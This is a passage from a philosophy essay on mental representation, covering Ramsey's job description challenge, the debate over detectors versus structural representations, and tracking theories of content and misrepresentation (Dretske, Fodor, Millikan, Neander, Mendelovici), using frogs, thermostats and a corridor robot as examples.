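When a theory in cognitive science calls a state a representation, Ramsey thinks we should want to know what makes it function as one. He separates this from the question of what gives a representation its particular content, for example why a state represents an edge and not a change of brightness. Philosophers often treat the two questions as one. Ramsey's job description challenge is to explain, in mechanical or computational terms, what the state does in its system that amounts to representing.

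Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, finds two constraints on an account of representation in Ramsey's discussion. The account should roughly fit the things people already call representations, such as maps, books and compass needles. It should also be neither so strict that it excludes useful cases nor so lax that nearly everything qualifies. A person interprets a paper map, but if the woman's edge cells needed an interpreter inside her head, the regress of little observers would return.

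A theory of content doesn't automatically meet the challenge. Millikan's conditions exclude tree rings, but she also says that a flow of adrenaline represents situations that call for strenuous activity, since its function is to prepare the body for them. Morgan, following Ramsey, replies that preparing the body seems no more like representing than filtering blood does.

Facchin says in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* that a representation must have content and must function as a representation. Mendelovici denies that the edge state meets the first requirement, if content means genuine aboutness. Ramsey's complaint concerns the second, so someone could accept either criticism without the other.

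### What passes and what fails

Ramsey considers four kinds of supposed representation. He accepts two, which he finds mostly in classical computational theories, which treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols. He rejects the other two, which are common in neuroscience and in work on artificial neural networks.

One kind of representation Ramsey accepts is the input–output representation. Suppose a machine multiplies by repeated addition, working out three times four by adding three fours. To explain how it does this, we have to describe one of its parts as an adder, and a part is an adder only if its inputs and outputs stand for numbers. Morgan doubts this argument because he thinks the point of breaking an ability into simpler ones is that the simpler parts need not represent what the whole system deals with. A system that recognises cups can consist of parts that represent nothing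 about cups. Ramsey could reply that those parts still represent something, such as brightness, but he would then have to explain why they represent it rather than just respond to it.

Ramsey also accepts structural representations, which work as models. A structural representation is a set of states whose relations to one another mirror the relations among the things represented, and which a system uses because of that likeness. Ramsey describes a driverless toy car that has to follow an S-shaped road. As the car moves forward, a rudder runs along an S-shaped groove inside the car and turns the front wheels. Another car instead has a rod that turns the steering wheel the opposite way when pushed. Both cars might get round the bends, but Ramsey thinks that only the groove stands in for the road, because the rod just passes on a push.

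Tacit representations, one of the kinds Ramsey rejects, are supposed to lie in the overall organisation of a system. For example, the connections in a neural network may lead it to give the right answers although no part of it stands for any particular fact. Ramsey thinks this shows only that the network is disposed to give those answers.

The other kind he rejects is the detector, also called a receptor or an indicator, which responds reliably to some condition and triggers further processing. The edge state, as described so far, is a detector. Ramsey objects that such states are everywhere. The metal strip in a thermostat responds to temperature. The immune system responds to infections, but we wouldn't ordinarily say that its job is to represent them. If a reliable response were enough to make a state a representation, the claim that thinking involves representations would be a "remarkably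 boring thesis". Ramsey prefers to call detectors "causal mediators".

Fred Dretske held, more strictly, that a detector represents a condition only if the system came to use it because of its connection with that condition. This requirement excludes a window that breaks when a stone hits it, but Facchin points out that it doesn't exclude the firing pin of a gun, even though guns don't represent anything. If the pin is touching the cartridge, somebody has probably pulled the trigger, and gun makers include pins because of this connection.

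### Three places on a line

A robot works in a corridor with a charger, a door 2 metres beyond the charger and a lift 3 metres beyond the door. It stores the three places as points at 0, 20 and 50 on a line, with ten units to the metre. To get from the charger to the lift, it subtracts 0 from 50, divides by ten and drives 5 metres. It can do this even if it has never made the trip and nobody has told it the distance.

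Suppose a second robot instead has three place detectors, one that switches on at the charger, one at the door and one at the lift. It can tell when it has reached one of these places, but the detectors carry no information about how far apart the places are. We could also give it a list of distances. The list would need three entries for three places but 45 for ten, while the first robot would need only ten points. The listed distances could also be inconsistent, such as 2 metres and 3 metres for the two parts of the trip and 4 metres for the whole, which can't happen with three points on a line.

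Paweł Gładziejewski has proposed four conditions for structural representation, which Facchin considers the most demanding account available:

1. The state and its target have a similar structure.
2. The system uses this similarity to guide its actions towards the target.
3. The state can do its work while separated from the target.
4. The system can detect errors in the state.

The first robot's points meet the first two conditions, because the gaps of 20 and 30 units match the gaps of 2 and 3 metres, and the robot uses the points to steer. They meet the third if the robot can plan its route through the corridor while it is in another building, where its sensors detect nothing from the corridor. Whether they meet the fourth depends on what else the robot has.

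Similarity alone would be a very weak condition for representation. The robot's points are also similar in structure to three birthdays 2 and 3 years apart, and they are perfectly similar to themselves. The points represent the corridor and not the birthdays because the robot uses them to get around the corridor. Ramsey instead argues that a model represents whatever the scientist is trying to explain. Morgan objects that a rat's inner map would then have had no definite content until somebody studied rats.

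Suppose a fault moves C from 50 to 40. The robot now computes 4 metres from the charger to the lift and 2 metres from the door to the lift, so it stops a metre short on both trips, though it still gets from the charger to the door. If it can detect that it hasn't reached the lift, perhaps with a lift detector, it can work out from this pattern that C is misplaced and move it back by ten units. If the lift detector wrongly switches on at the door, the robot may stop there, but that fault has no implications for the distances. Whether either fault makes a state wrong or merely unhelpful depends on one's theory of error.

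### Is the difference one of kind?

Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski think that detectors and structural representations differ in kind. According to Facchin, they allow that a detector may resemble what it detects, but say that the resemblance doesn't help the system work. A thermostat's strip gets longer as the room gets warmer. If an engineer scrambled the lengths, so that the strip was longest when the room was mild, the heating would work as before, as long as each length still corresponded to one temperature and caused the right response. But if she scrambled the robot's points, it would drive to the wrong places.

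Morgan thinks detectors do not differ in kind from representations that share a structure with their targets. Many detectors have states that vary in proportion to some quantity, so the relations among those states mirror relations among amounts of the quantity. He calls these detectors "analogue", roughly in David Lewis's sense. Corey Maley has defended and extended Lewis's account, distinguishing analogue from continuous representation. A clock hand can move in steps and still be analogue, because its angle of rotation increases with the time. Even a detector with only two states shares a simple structure with its target. Morgan compares a car's oil light with its fuel gauge. Both are measuring instruments, although the light makes fewer distinctions.

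Morgan also compares Dretske's account of detectors with the psychologist C. R. Gallistel's account of structural representations. Gallistel requires that a state mirror something, that causal relations maintain the likeness, and that the state guide behaviour towards the thing it mirrors. Morgan thinks this is practically the same as Dretske's account, since any state that reliably varies with its target will mirror it to some extent. The internal clocks that keep animals and plants in step with day and night satisfy both accounts. The 47-hour clock of a Somalian cavefish, which evolved for millions of years without sunlight, satisfies neither. Nirshberg and Shapiro similarly think that detectors and structural representations differ only in degree.

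This shows that detectors and their targets are alike in structure, but the scrambling argument was about whether the system uses the likeness. Facchin tries to show that it does. If the room goes from cold to mild to hot while the strip goes through its states for cold, hot and mild, the thermostat will malfunction. So the thermostat depends on a likeness between the order of the strip's states and the order of the room's temperatures.

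Once each state of the thermostat matches its temperature, the order of the states is fixed. We can change the lengths of the strip without breaking these matches, but any change to the order would break them. The malfunction therefore gives us no reason to think that the thermostat uses the order as well as the individual matches. The robot, by contrast, uses the distances between its points as well as the points themselves.

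### Detectors that meet every condition

Facchin has better examples for the other two conditions. In one robot, a touch unit fed its own noisy output back into itself. When the robot lost contact with its target, this activity made it spin round and look for the target, so a detector guided action towards something absent. In another robot, some units compared the input each sense received with the input it should have received, given what the rest of the robot was doing. The mismatch drove the motors, and the robot learned to find a reward in a T-shaped maze. Facchin thinks this robot's detectors met all four conditions.

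Facchin thinks the four conditions are too weak, though one could instead conclude that these detectors are representations. His argument uses an imaginary smoke alarm. Fires in a building produce heavy fumes, which linger near the floor where a detector on the ceiling can't sense them. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores charge for as long as the detector senses a fire and then keeps the alarm ringing after the fire is out. A longer fire produces more fumes and stores more charge, so the alarm rings for longer. A timer and a heat sensor switch it off if there was never any heat. The capacitor's charge therefore varies with fumes that it never touches, and the device can correct a false alarm. Facchin thinks the capacitor meets all four conditions but is just a battery, not a representation.

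Anyone who doubts that the capacitor's charge is a representation should probably have doubts about the groove in Ramsey's toy car too. The charge runs down roughly as the fumes clear, much as the groove bends where the road bends. In both cases the match makes the device do the right thing at the right time. If anything, the capacitor has more of the four features, because the car can't detect that it has left the road. The robot in the corridor is a clearer case of representation than either, because it can combine its points to answer a question about any pair of places.

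### Artiga's dilemma

In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga thinks the two sides are talking past each other because they mean different things by "using a structure". He distinguishes five readings of the phrase, each stricter than the last.

| What the reading requires | Something that meets it |
|---|---|
| The likeness helps to explain why the system succeeds | A cell in a cricket's ear that switches on when it receives a bat's ultrasound |
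| The system uses relations among its states, not only the states | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar |
| Some part of the system responds to those relations | Neurons that, on one hypothesis, fire in step when a colour and a shape belong to the same object |
| The system performs varied calculations on the states | An insect's comparison of a stored view of a landmark with its present view |
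| The system can do this without current input from the target | A rat's place cells, if it uses them to plan a route |

Artiga agrees with Morgan and Facchin that ordinary detectors meet the weakest reading, but these detectors often fail the next one. The cricket's cell fires about 50 times faster when it is on than when it is off. Artiga imagines an injection that makes it fire 100 times faster instead. The cricket would escape from bats just as well, as long as "on" still correlated with ultrasound. By contrast, a traveller who uses a map to get from Paris to Berlin relies on the distances and connections between the dots, as well as on which dot is which city.

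Defenders of structural representation want it to be clearly different from detection, and clearly a case of representation because it uses structure. Artiga doubts that any of the five readings meets both requirements. The weaker readings include detectors, or simple links between two detectors. The stricter ones exclude these, but then something other than structure may be what makes the states representations. For example, a rat planning a route is dealing with places it can't currently sense, which is already a good reason to call its states representations. The features that the stricter readings add can also occur separately. Some biological clocks keep time for days without any light, which is a very simple kind of offline use.

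Artiga is right that "structural representation" covers a mixed group, but his argument about credit is less convincing for the robot. Without the match between its points and the corridor, the robot could still run calculations in another building, but they wouldn't help it find the lift. Its ability to work offline and its having the right structure together explain its success, so there may be no answer to which of them makes its points representations.

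### In defence of detectors

Ramsey's argument against counting detectors as representations relies partly on an example. Someone might plant a tree where its shadow will fall on a bench at noon. She exploits the connection between the shadow and the sun's position, but she uses it for shade, not for information. So a useful connection is not enough to make something a representation.

Morgan replies that this doesn't show that detectors are *not* representations. Fruit flies have temperature-sensitive neurons that help them avoid extreme heat. These neurons keep the fly cool, as the tree keeps the gardener cool, but they might also give the fly information about where the heat is, just as a man who reads the forecast to decide whether to take his umbrella still learns about the weather.

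He also suspects a double standard. The length of the tree's shadow mirrors the height of the sun, so the tree is as much a counterexample to structural representation as to detection. Ramsey could say that a structural representation must guide action towards the thing it mirrors, and that the gardener's action isn't directed at the sun. But Dretske sets the same condition for detectors. On his account, a frog's bug detector represents bugs because it controls the frog's tongue, and the tongue's success depends on whether there is a bug.

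Other philosophers question Ramsey's standard. According to Ward, Rupert argues that a scientific notion of representation need not match the ordinary one, and that detectors can be genuine mental representations when they are parts of a cognitive system. This would distinguish the edge state from a firing pin, but we would still need to know what makes a system cognitive.

It may also be a mistake to consider the edge cells one at a time. A single cell looks like a relay, but later stages of vision find the outline of the cup by joining responses from many cells, and presumably have to join those that respond to neighbouring parts of the rim at similar angles. If so, they may be using relations among the responses, as Artiga's second reading requires. The fact that neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the scene wouldn't show this, because, as Artiga notes, that layout may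 just reduce the wiring needed. We would need to know what happens to the outline when the relations change but each cell's own response stays the same.

Even the label "edge detector" can be misleading, because knowing what a state responds to is not enough to know its function. Morgan describes an artificial network that learned to work out the shapes of objects from their shading. Some of its units responded very much like the supposed edge and line detectors in the brain, but the network used them to extract information about curvature.

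### Commands

Nearly all of these examples concern states that carry information about the world. Ward points out that neuroscientists also talk about representations of what to do, such as motor commands. A command to grasp a cup doesn't detect a grasp and needn't resemble one in structure, so we can't use detection or structural likeness to decide when a command is a representation.

Ward thinks a state of this kind is a representation if and only if it makes a specific contribution to some outcome and could bring about that outcome through different behaviours. "Specific" means roughly that small changes in the state would make small changes in the outcome. When the woman reaches for her cup, a state in her premotor cortex might produce a grasp with whichever fingers are free, from whatever position her hand is in. Calling it a representation of grasping helps explain why she succeeds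 in such varied conditions. By contrast, a nerve cell that runs from her spinal cord to a muscle can make the muscle contract in only one way. Ward calls this a "trigger" and denies that it represents a command to contract. The cerebellum helps the woman keep her balance while she throws a ball, but its balancing states do not represent throwing, because their contribution isn't specific to throwing.

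One problem is how to count behaviours. A heart can pump blood at 80 beats a minute or at 90, and if these are different behaviours, the heart seems to count as a representation. Ward suggests that what scientists are trying to explain might determine which differences matter, or that we should count only the differences that matter to whatever part of the system uses the state. Ward admits that the first reply makes representation relative to scientists' explanatory aims, and that the second may be circular.

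Ward takes no position on detectors, but Tyler Burge offers a similar test. He thinks perception begins when a system can represent something as the same despite large changes in stimulation, as when the cup looks the same size from across the room. The edge cells respond to a change of brightness on one part of the retina, and if the woman moves her eyes, other cells respond instead, so on Burge's view the edge state probably only registers stimulation. A later state that tracks the cup's size could be a representation even if she never became aware of that state.

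### What is left of the concession

If Ramsey is right about detectors, tracking alone is not enough for representation, even in the weaker sense. Mendelovici's TR-representation requires a functional role as well as tracking, but a relay also has a functional role, so she would have to say which roles count. The objection is a bigger problem for Kriegel, because he accepts that a thermometer objectively represents the temperature. He could keep the facts about tracking and stop calling it representation.

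On Ramsey's view, some unconscious states that are not detectors would also not count as representations. For example, the visual system's assumption that light comes from above might be a tacit representation. If so, Ramsey would call it a mere disposition to interpret shading in a certain way.

If detectors do count as representations, the concession stands but grants less. Morgan accepts that even plants contain representations, and concludes that representation of this kind isn't distinctively mental. Phenomenal intentionality theorists needn't object, since Mendelovici already calls it "non-mental", but cognitive scientists might, because the edge state would be credited only with something that a sunflower's internal clock also has.

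Phenomenal intentionality theorists could instead reserve the weaker term "representation" for states that do more than track, such as the robot's points or Ward's flexible commands. This would concede more, because there is a real difference between a map and a relay whether or not anyone feels anything. The term would cover a rat's place cells if the rat plans with them. Whether it covered the woman's edge cells would depend on whether later stages of vision use the relations among those cells' responses, which is a question for vision scientists rather than for a theory of consciousness.

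## Does the possibility of error turn tracking into genuine content?

Smoke in a forest can mean that there is a fire, but it can't be wrong about the fire. If it came from a film crew's smoke machine, it never meant fire. A hiker who sees the smoke and believes there is a fire can be wrong, and his belief is about a fire even if there isn't one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* makes the same point about measles. A girl's spots mean that she has measles only if she has it, but someone can say she has measles when she doesn't.

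According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers often regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representation. This might help tracking theorists answer the objection that a causal chain is not enough for aboutness. If the edge state can be wrong about an edge, it differs from smoke and tree rings, which can't be wrong about what caused them. But tracking theorists still have to explain what makes the state wrong and show that it is wrong in the way a false belief is.

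### A hundred firings

Frogs snap at flies and at small pellets flicked past them. Suppose a cell in a frog's visual system fires 100 times, 90 in response to flies and 10 in response to pellets. How many of those firings were mistakes?

| Content of the firing | Correct | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| "Fly" | 90 | 10 |
| "Small, dark, moving thing" | 100 | 0 |
| "Fly or pellet" | 100 | 0 |

The firing record is the same in every row. We can't tell what counts as a mistake until we know the content, so we can't use mistakes to identify it.

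On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Flies and pellets both cause the cell to fire, so its content is "fly or pellet", and firing at a pellet is not an error. If a passing seed also makes the cell fire, the content becomes "fly or pellet or seed". The cell can never be wrong, because anything that makes it fire becomes part of what it represents. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem (a disjunction is a list of alternatives joined by "or"). Nobody holds the simple theory, but every tracking theory must either exclude pellets from the content or explain why they belong in it.

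We can't identify what a signal represents by picking its most common cause. By that rule, the frog's cell represents flies this afternoon, but if a researcher spent the next week flicking 900 pellets at the frog, the cell would come to represent pellets. Some signals are also mostly false alarms. Beavers splash their tails to warn one another of danger, and since ignoring a wolf is more dangerous for a beaver than hiding from nothing, a warning could be useful even if 90 splashes in 100 were mistaken.

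Another suggestion is that a state represents only what causes it in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This would explain why a fox seen in fog isn't part of what someone's "dog" thoughts are about. But a pellet can fool the frog even in perfect light. The restriction also doesn't exclude the pattern of light on the frog's retina, which causes the cell to fire whenever a fly does.

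### Dretske and Fodor

Fred Dretske began with a strict notion of indication, in which one thing indicates another if, in the local circumstances, it never occurs without the other. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it would stop doing so if squirrels started pressing the buttons. Indication leaves no room for error, so Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, which it can fail to do.

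In Dretske's mature theory, as Kriegel sets it out, a state gets this function through learning. The animal comes to use states of one type to produce a certain movement because past states of that type depended on a certain condition.

If an animal learned to snap during a period when only flies set off the cell, a pellet that sets it off today causes a mistake. But during that period the cell would also have indicated small, dark, moving things, and it would have indicated flies only by indicating those. Dretske noticed the same difficulty in some ocean bacteria, whose tiny internal magnets guide them down to mud with little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can lead them up to their deaths. This is a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

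Dretske's first solution, in 1986, required the animal to be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If a frog could learn to recognise flies by their buzz, and then by their smell, no fixed list of stimuli would fit all its responses as well as "fly" does. Barry Loewer replied that learning ends at death, so the list is finite. The requirement also seems to imply that innate perception has no determinate content. Dretske later dropped the requirement for content in general but kept it for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

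Requiring strict indication also creates a problem. If even one in a hundred of the cell's firings during the learning period was at a seed, the cell did not strictly indicate flies, so it could not have acquired the function of indicating flies because it indicated them.

Fodor's theory relies on asymmetric dependence between causal connections rather than on functions. A cow on a dark night can make someone think "horse", but only because horses make people think "horse". If horses stopped having this effect, cows would too, but horses would still have it if cows did not. The thought is about horses because its other causal connections depend on its connection with horses, and not the other way round.

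To apply this to the frog, suppose flies turned white and no longer set off the cell. Pellets would still set it off, so the pellet connection does not depend on the fly connection. But if small, dark, moving things stopped setting off the cell, neither flies nor pellets would set it off. This suggests that the content is "small, dark, moving thing". But the same reasoning also suggests that the content is "dark spot moving across the retina", because if those spots stopped setting off the cell, small, dark, moving things would stop too. Mendelovici and Bourget mention a similar objection, that a "horse" thought would turn out to be about the sensory effects of horses.

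### Millikan and Neander

On Millikan's theory, what a state represents depends on the system that uses it, which in the frog is the system that catches prey. That system helped the frog's ancestors survive only when there was food where they snapped, so the cell's firing represents frog food, and firing at a pellet is a mistake. The cell need not have been perfectly reliable, only reliable enough for the frogs to benefit. The theory also gives a reason to deny that the firing represents the retinal image, since the image without the food would not have helped the frogs survive.

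But successful snaps also depended on other things, such as oxygen and gravity, which Millikan can exclude because they don't vary with the firing. Infection is harder to exclude. Suppose that 5 of the 90 flies carried a disease that kills frogs. Snapping at such flies never helped any ancestor, so perhaps the content is "uninfected food" and the frog made 15 mistakes, not 10. That content seems too specific for a cell in a frog's visual system.

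Paul Pietroski invented a creature called the kimu to make a related objection. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation let some of them detect red. They enjoyed seeing it, and climbed a hill each morning to watch the sunrise. This happened to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunted in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spread. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's brain state represents the absence of snorf, even though a kimu might happily walk into a crowd of snorf that were carrying a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. She points out that animals seem to represent some things as food, although they cannot see whether something is nutritious.

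On Karen Neander's theory, the kimu's perceptual state represents red. She holds that a perceptual state represents whatever the perceptual system has the function of responding to by producing that state. Evolution can select a system only for sensitivities it has. The frog's visual system was never sensitive to nutrition, so evolution could not have selected it for responding to food. Evolution selected it for responding to small, dark, moving things because they were often nutritious. To avoid implying that the frog represents patterns of light on its retina, Neander adds that the system responded to those patterns *as a means* of responding to things at a distance, and not the reverse.

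The pellets do not cause mistakes on this theory, but a frog with a certain kind of brain damage does make a mistake when it tries to catch an experimenter's hand, or even its own leg. Neander thinks the content "small, dark, moving thing" also fits the science of vision better, because scientists usually suppose that vision represents an object's visible features before invisible ones such as its food value.

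| Theory | Content of the frog's state | Mistakes in 100 firings |
|---|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | "Fly or pellet" | 0 |
| Dretske | "Fly" or "small, dark, moving thing", with no clear way to decide | 10 or 0 |
| Fodor | "Small, dark, moving thing", or possibly a pattern on the retina | 0 |
| Millikan | "Frog food" | 10, if all the flies were good to eat |
| Neander | "Small, dark, moving thing" | 0 |

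### Does the frog's history settle it?

Fodor argued that evolution could not favour "fly" over "small, dark, moving thing" if the two occurred together in the frog's pond. The usual reply is that evolution selects a trait for only some of its effects. Hearts make a thumping noise when they pump, for example, but they spread because they pumped. This reply is good when only one of the properties helped the trait spread. But the frog fed by detecting small, dark, moving things, so both detecting them and eating flies helped its trait spread.

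Neander describes a similar chain in antelopes. A gene changed the shape of their haemoglobin, which increased their oxygen uptake. This let them graze on higher ground, where they ate better and had more young. Evolution selected the gene for all of these effects. The selection history includes the whole chain, and Millikan and Neander each use a rule to pick out the part that fixes content. Each rule gives a fairly definite answer, but a biologist could know everything about frogs and their ancestors without knowing which rule to use.

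Dennett and David Papineau think the content of simple states like the frog's is indeterminate, and that this is not a problem. Frances Egan, who is more critical of the theories themselves, wrote in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* that none of the informational or teleological theories on offer picks out content as fine-grained and determinate as we assume mental representations have. This resembles the problem of rabbits and their parts, but here it makes some errors indeterminate too. If nothing determines whether the content is "frog food" or "small, dark, moving thing", then nothing determines whether the frog was mistaken about the pellets, though it would still be mistaken about the experimenter's hand.

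### The swamp duplicate

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collide by chance and form an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, talks and behaves just as Davidson would, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If functions come from evolution or learning, none of his parts has a function. On the theories of Dretske, Millikan and Neander, none of his states then has content, so he has no beliefs, true or false.

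Many people find this absurd. Dretske tried to weaken the intuition by imagining that a storm in a junkyard assembles a duplicate of his old car, except that its "fuel gauge" doesn't move. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it isn't failing to do its job, though we might want to call it broken. Millikan and Neander argue that because they are investigating what intentionality really is, intuitions about Swampman don't matter much. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but was not H2O would not be water, and likewise a creature that seemed to have thoughts might not have any.

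That comparison is less persuasive if Swampman is conscious. Many philosophers think that whether someone is conscious depends only on what is going on inside him at the time. If so, Swampman can have a red sensation, and it presumably seems to him that something is red, which looks like an intentional state. Dretske answers that Swampman isn't conscious either. Phenomenal intentionality theorists can say that his experiences are about things because of how they feel.

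The Swampman case tells us less about unconscious processing. Suppose the swamp produces a frog that snaps 100 times and catches 90 flies. It is not so absurd to say that none of its cells' firings is correct or mistaken, as long as we can still describe what the cells respond to and how they help the frog eat. The strong intuition about Swampman seems to concern his thoughts and experiences, not his edge-detecting cells. But a biologist who didn't know the frog's origin would describe its cells exactly as she describes those of other frogs, and learning about the swamp would not obviously change her account of how they work.

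### Is a failure a falsehood?

Even if Millikan is right about the function of the frog's cell, it is not clear that firing at a pellet makes the cell's state *false*. When a heart stops, it fails to perform its function, but it does not misrepresent anything. Phenomenal intentionality theorists can say the same about the cell.

Millikan can reply that she doesn't equate error with malfunction. A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet is working properly but is unlucky, because the food its prey-catching system needs isn't there. Conversely, if damage makes the cell fire at random, it may happen to fire just as a fly goes past. Its firing then corresponds to the presence of food, even though the cell is malfunctioning. Similarly, a sensible person can be misled into a false belief, and a confused person can arrive at a true one by luck.

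However, many healthy organs end up in the wrong conditions. In a smoke-filled room, a man's lungs keep expanding even when there is too little oxygen for breathing to help him, but nobody would call his breaths false. Millikan needs to distinguish these breaths from the frog's neural firings, and she can, because the firings correspond to conditions according to a rule. A firing at a given place and time corresponds to food at that place and time, much as a beaver's splash corresponds to danger nearby.

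The possibility of error is a real difference, but it may not be enough to turn tracking into genuine content. The flow of adrenaline that Millikan treats as a representation also follows a rule, but it is strange to call it false when no strenuous activity turns out to be needed. A phenomenal intentionality theorist can accept that the rule divides the frog's firings into those that meet a certain condition and those that do not. Calling the two groups "true" and "false" adds nothing unless the firings were already about food.

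Charles Siewert, in *The Significance of Consciousness* (1998), argues that an experience can be accurate or inaccurate without anyone interpreting it. When the rim of a cup looks round to a woman, her experience is accurate if something round is there and inaccurate if not. Ink marks on a page, by contrast, are accurate or inaccurate only because people interpret them. Siewert concludes that the felt character of an experience is enough to make it accurate or inaccurate, and so enough for intentionality.

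A tracking theorist can agree that the experience needs no interpreter, but claim that the rim looks round to the woman *because* the relevant state tracks roundness. Siewert's example doesn't show that feeling comes first or that unfelt states can't be accurate, and a tracking theorist will say that the frog's state needs no interpreter either. But in the example, we know that the woman's experience would be inaccurate if the rim were square, and we can test theories of content against this knowledge. We have no such knowledge about the frog and the pellet, so when the frog makes 10 mistakes on Millikan's theory and none on Neander's, it is hard to say which theory is right.

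### Being wrong in the same way every time

If content comes from tracking, states that track something usefully can't be wrong all the time. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that this is a serious fault in tracking theories. She compares representations with tests. An aptitude test might give a student much the same score every time but measure hours of preparation rather than aptitude. Similarly, a representation might respond to the same things every time and always misrepresent them.

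Colour experience is an example if objects lack the colours they seem to have. A woman's car looks red to her whenever she sees it, and this helps her to find it in a car park, although it isn't red. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, gives three conditions for this kind of error:

1. The state represents a certain property.
2. Whenever the organism uses it to attribute the property to something, the attribution is false.
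3. These attributions reliably occur in the presence of some other condition.

On a theory like Millikan's, the "red" state would represent whatever it corresponded to when it helped the woman's ancestors. If there were no colours then either, it helped them by tracking something else, such as the way surfaces reflect light, so it correctly represents this. The theory allows for reliable error if the environment has changed, for example if there used to be colours but no longer are. But if the state is still useful for tracking reflected light, evolution will eventually make this its content, and the error will disappear. Fodor's theory has a related problem. He would have to say that the strong connection between reflected light and the state depends on a connection between colours and the state that has never operated.

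Mendelovici argues that tracking theories tie accuracy to some other kind of success, such as being useful or having a robust cause. On these theories, a state can be inaccurate only if it also fails in that other way. On Millikan's theory, for example, each of the frog's 10 mistakes is also a snap that brings no food.

Mendelovici thinks tracking theories let us draw conclusions about the world too easily. Someone who wants to know whether Bigfoot exists should look for Bigfoot or its footprints. But if a tracking theory is true, we can show that objects have colours without examining any, by noting that we have useful colour experiences. Artiga (2013), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, replies that teleological theories can allow for most cases of reliable misrepresentation, that the remaining cases are no objection, and that these theories do not commit anyone to a problematic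 view about colour. A tracking theorist might also say that colour experiences represent reflected light. Mendelovici answers with evidence from introspection and behaviour, the kind used in the mismatch argument.

We have no introspective evidence about unconscious states, but one of her other examples suggests that behavioural evidence could be enough. People can recognise a dictionary in a dark room by how heavy it feels. They may also infer, wrongly, that it would be hard to lift on the moon. One explanation is that they represent heaviness as a property of the book itself but track a relation between the book and the Earth. On this explanation, they recognise the book because they track that relation, and their inference fails because they misrepresent heaviness.

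Later stages of vision could treat an unfelt state in the same way, using it successfully to tell things apart but regularly making wrong inferences from it. Scientists might then have reason to say that the state reliably misrepresents. So if Mendelovici's argument works, it shows that content involves more than tracking, but not that the missing ingredient is consciousness, since it could be the state's role in inference.

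### Learning from mistakes

Fodor contrasted frogs with Macbeth, who is startled by a dagger that isn't there. Macbeth can discover his mistake, whereas a frog has no way to tell flies from pellets. Bielecka and Miłkowski build on this idea in *Representationalism and Rationality*. They argue that contents are real, not just a convenient way to describe a system, because we need misrepresentation to explain how agents fail and learn from their mistakes.

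They begin with a whole person. Alice waits for a bus that usually comes at 9:05, not knowing that the company cancelled the service the day before. If we could not say that she had a false belief, her waiting would look irrational. They then extend the argument to processes that people are unaware of. In some experiments, people hold back an action in response to a signal that the researchers have masked so that nobody consciously sees it. Suppose that Bob's unconscious control system gets this wrong at first and then improves. In simplified form, the argument is:

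1. Bob's unconscious mechanisms are working properly.
2. If they were working properly and represented his situation well enough, they would select actions likely to achieve his goals.
3. At first, they select actions that are not likely to achieve his goals.
4. So they do not represent his situation well enough.

It follows that Bob's mechanisms don't represent his situation well enough, but not that they represent it wrongly. A river doesn't represent anyone's situation well enough either, because it doesn't represent anything. We can conclude that Bob's mechanisms represent his situation wrongly only if we already know that they represent it. Bielecka and Miłkowski would point to Bob's learning, since they think he becomes more successful because his representations become more accurate. An opponent will say that something inside Bob has come to correspond better with the signals, and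 that this explains his success whether or not we call it accuracy.

Bielecka and Miłkowski accept that not every correction involves representation. The Watt governor on a steam engine lets in less steam when the engine runs too fast. It measures and controls the speed, but it does not check whether its measurement is right. A more advanced controller could compare two independent readings of the speed and adjust when they disagree. They think a mechanism can misrepresent only if it is sensitive to accuracy in some such way. By this standard, the edge state would not be capable of misrepresenting merely because it is useful and sometimes fails.

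Suppose the frog can taste what it catches, and that after 10 pellets the taste makes its cell respond less to things that move as pellets do. Of its next 100 firings, 98 are at flies and 2 at pellets, although as many pellets go past as before. If the content is "small, dark, moving thing", the cell has got worse, because it now misses many such things, but if the content is "food", it has got better. It makes sense to choose "food", because the change was caused by snaps that brought no food and made them less frequent. Error correction therefore gives us a reason to prefer one content to another, which the firing record alone did not.

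Error detection is a limited reason to attribute genuine content. If someone coated the pellets with fly juice, the frog would swallow them and learn nothing, so perhaps the content is only "thing that tastes like a fly". Further checks could catch more errors. A frog that later felt ill might learn to avoid coated pellets too, and a controller with three speed readings can catch some errors that it would miss with two. But even Alice could miss an error if the timetable she consulted had the same mistake as her memory. Sensitivity to error comes in degrees, and people have much more of it than frogs.

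### A difference of kind or of degree?

The frog's cell differs in kind from smoke. If evolution gives the cell a function, it can fail at that function whether or not anyone is watching, whereas smoke has no function to fail at. But hearts and lungs can fail too. Among things with functions, a state seems closer to belief when it corresponds to conditions by a rule, other processes use it because of that correspondence, and those processes can correct it when it goes wrong. These features come in degrees, and none of them seems to require feeling.

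Phenomenal intentionality theorists can therefore allow scientists to say that an unconscious state was in error, and to mean more by this than that the state had an unusual cause. If a stray pulse sets off the woman's edge cells, and later stages of vision override them because other signals indicate no edge, calling the cells' response a mistake is useful. It is useful only because of facts about tracking or functional role, which these theorists already accept.

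Phenomenal intentionality theorists can't easily rest their case on error alone. Searle defined intentional states as those with conditions of satisfaction, and a frog that corrects itself by taste has states that seem to meet or fail such conditions, even if the conditions are a little vague. To deny that these states are about food, phenomenal intentionality theorists need a requirement besides accuracy, such as Searle's aspects or Mendelovici's demand that someone entertain the content. A tracking theorist who thinks accuracy is enough will see no reason to add either.

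## What can representations without intentionality explain?

Mendelovici and other phenomenal intentionality theorists think vision science would lose little or nothing if no state of the woman's early visual system were about anything. David Marr's theory of edge detection is a good test of this claim because we can follow it one step at a time.

### A row of brightness values

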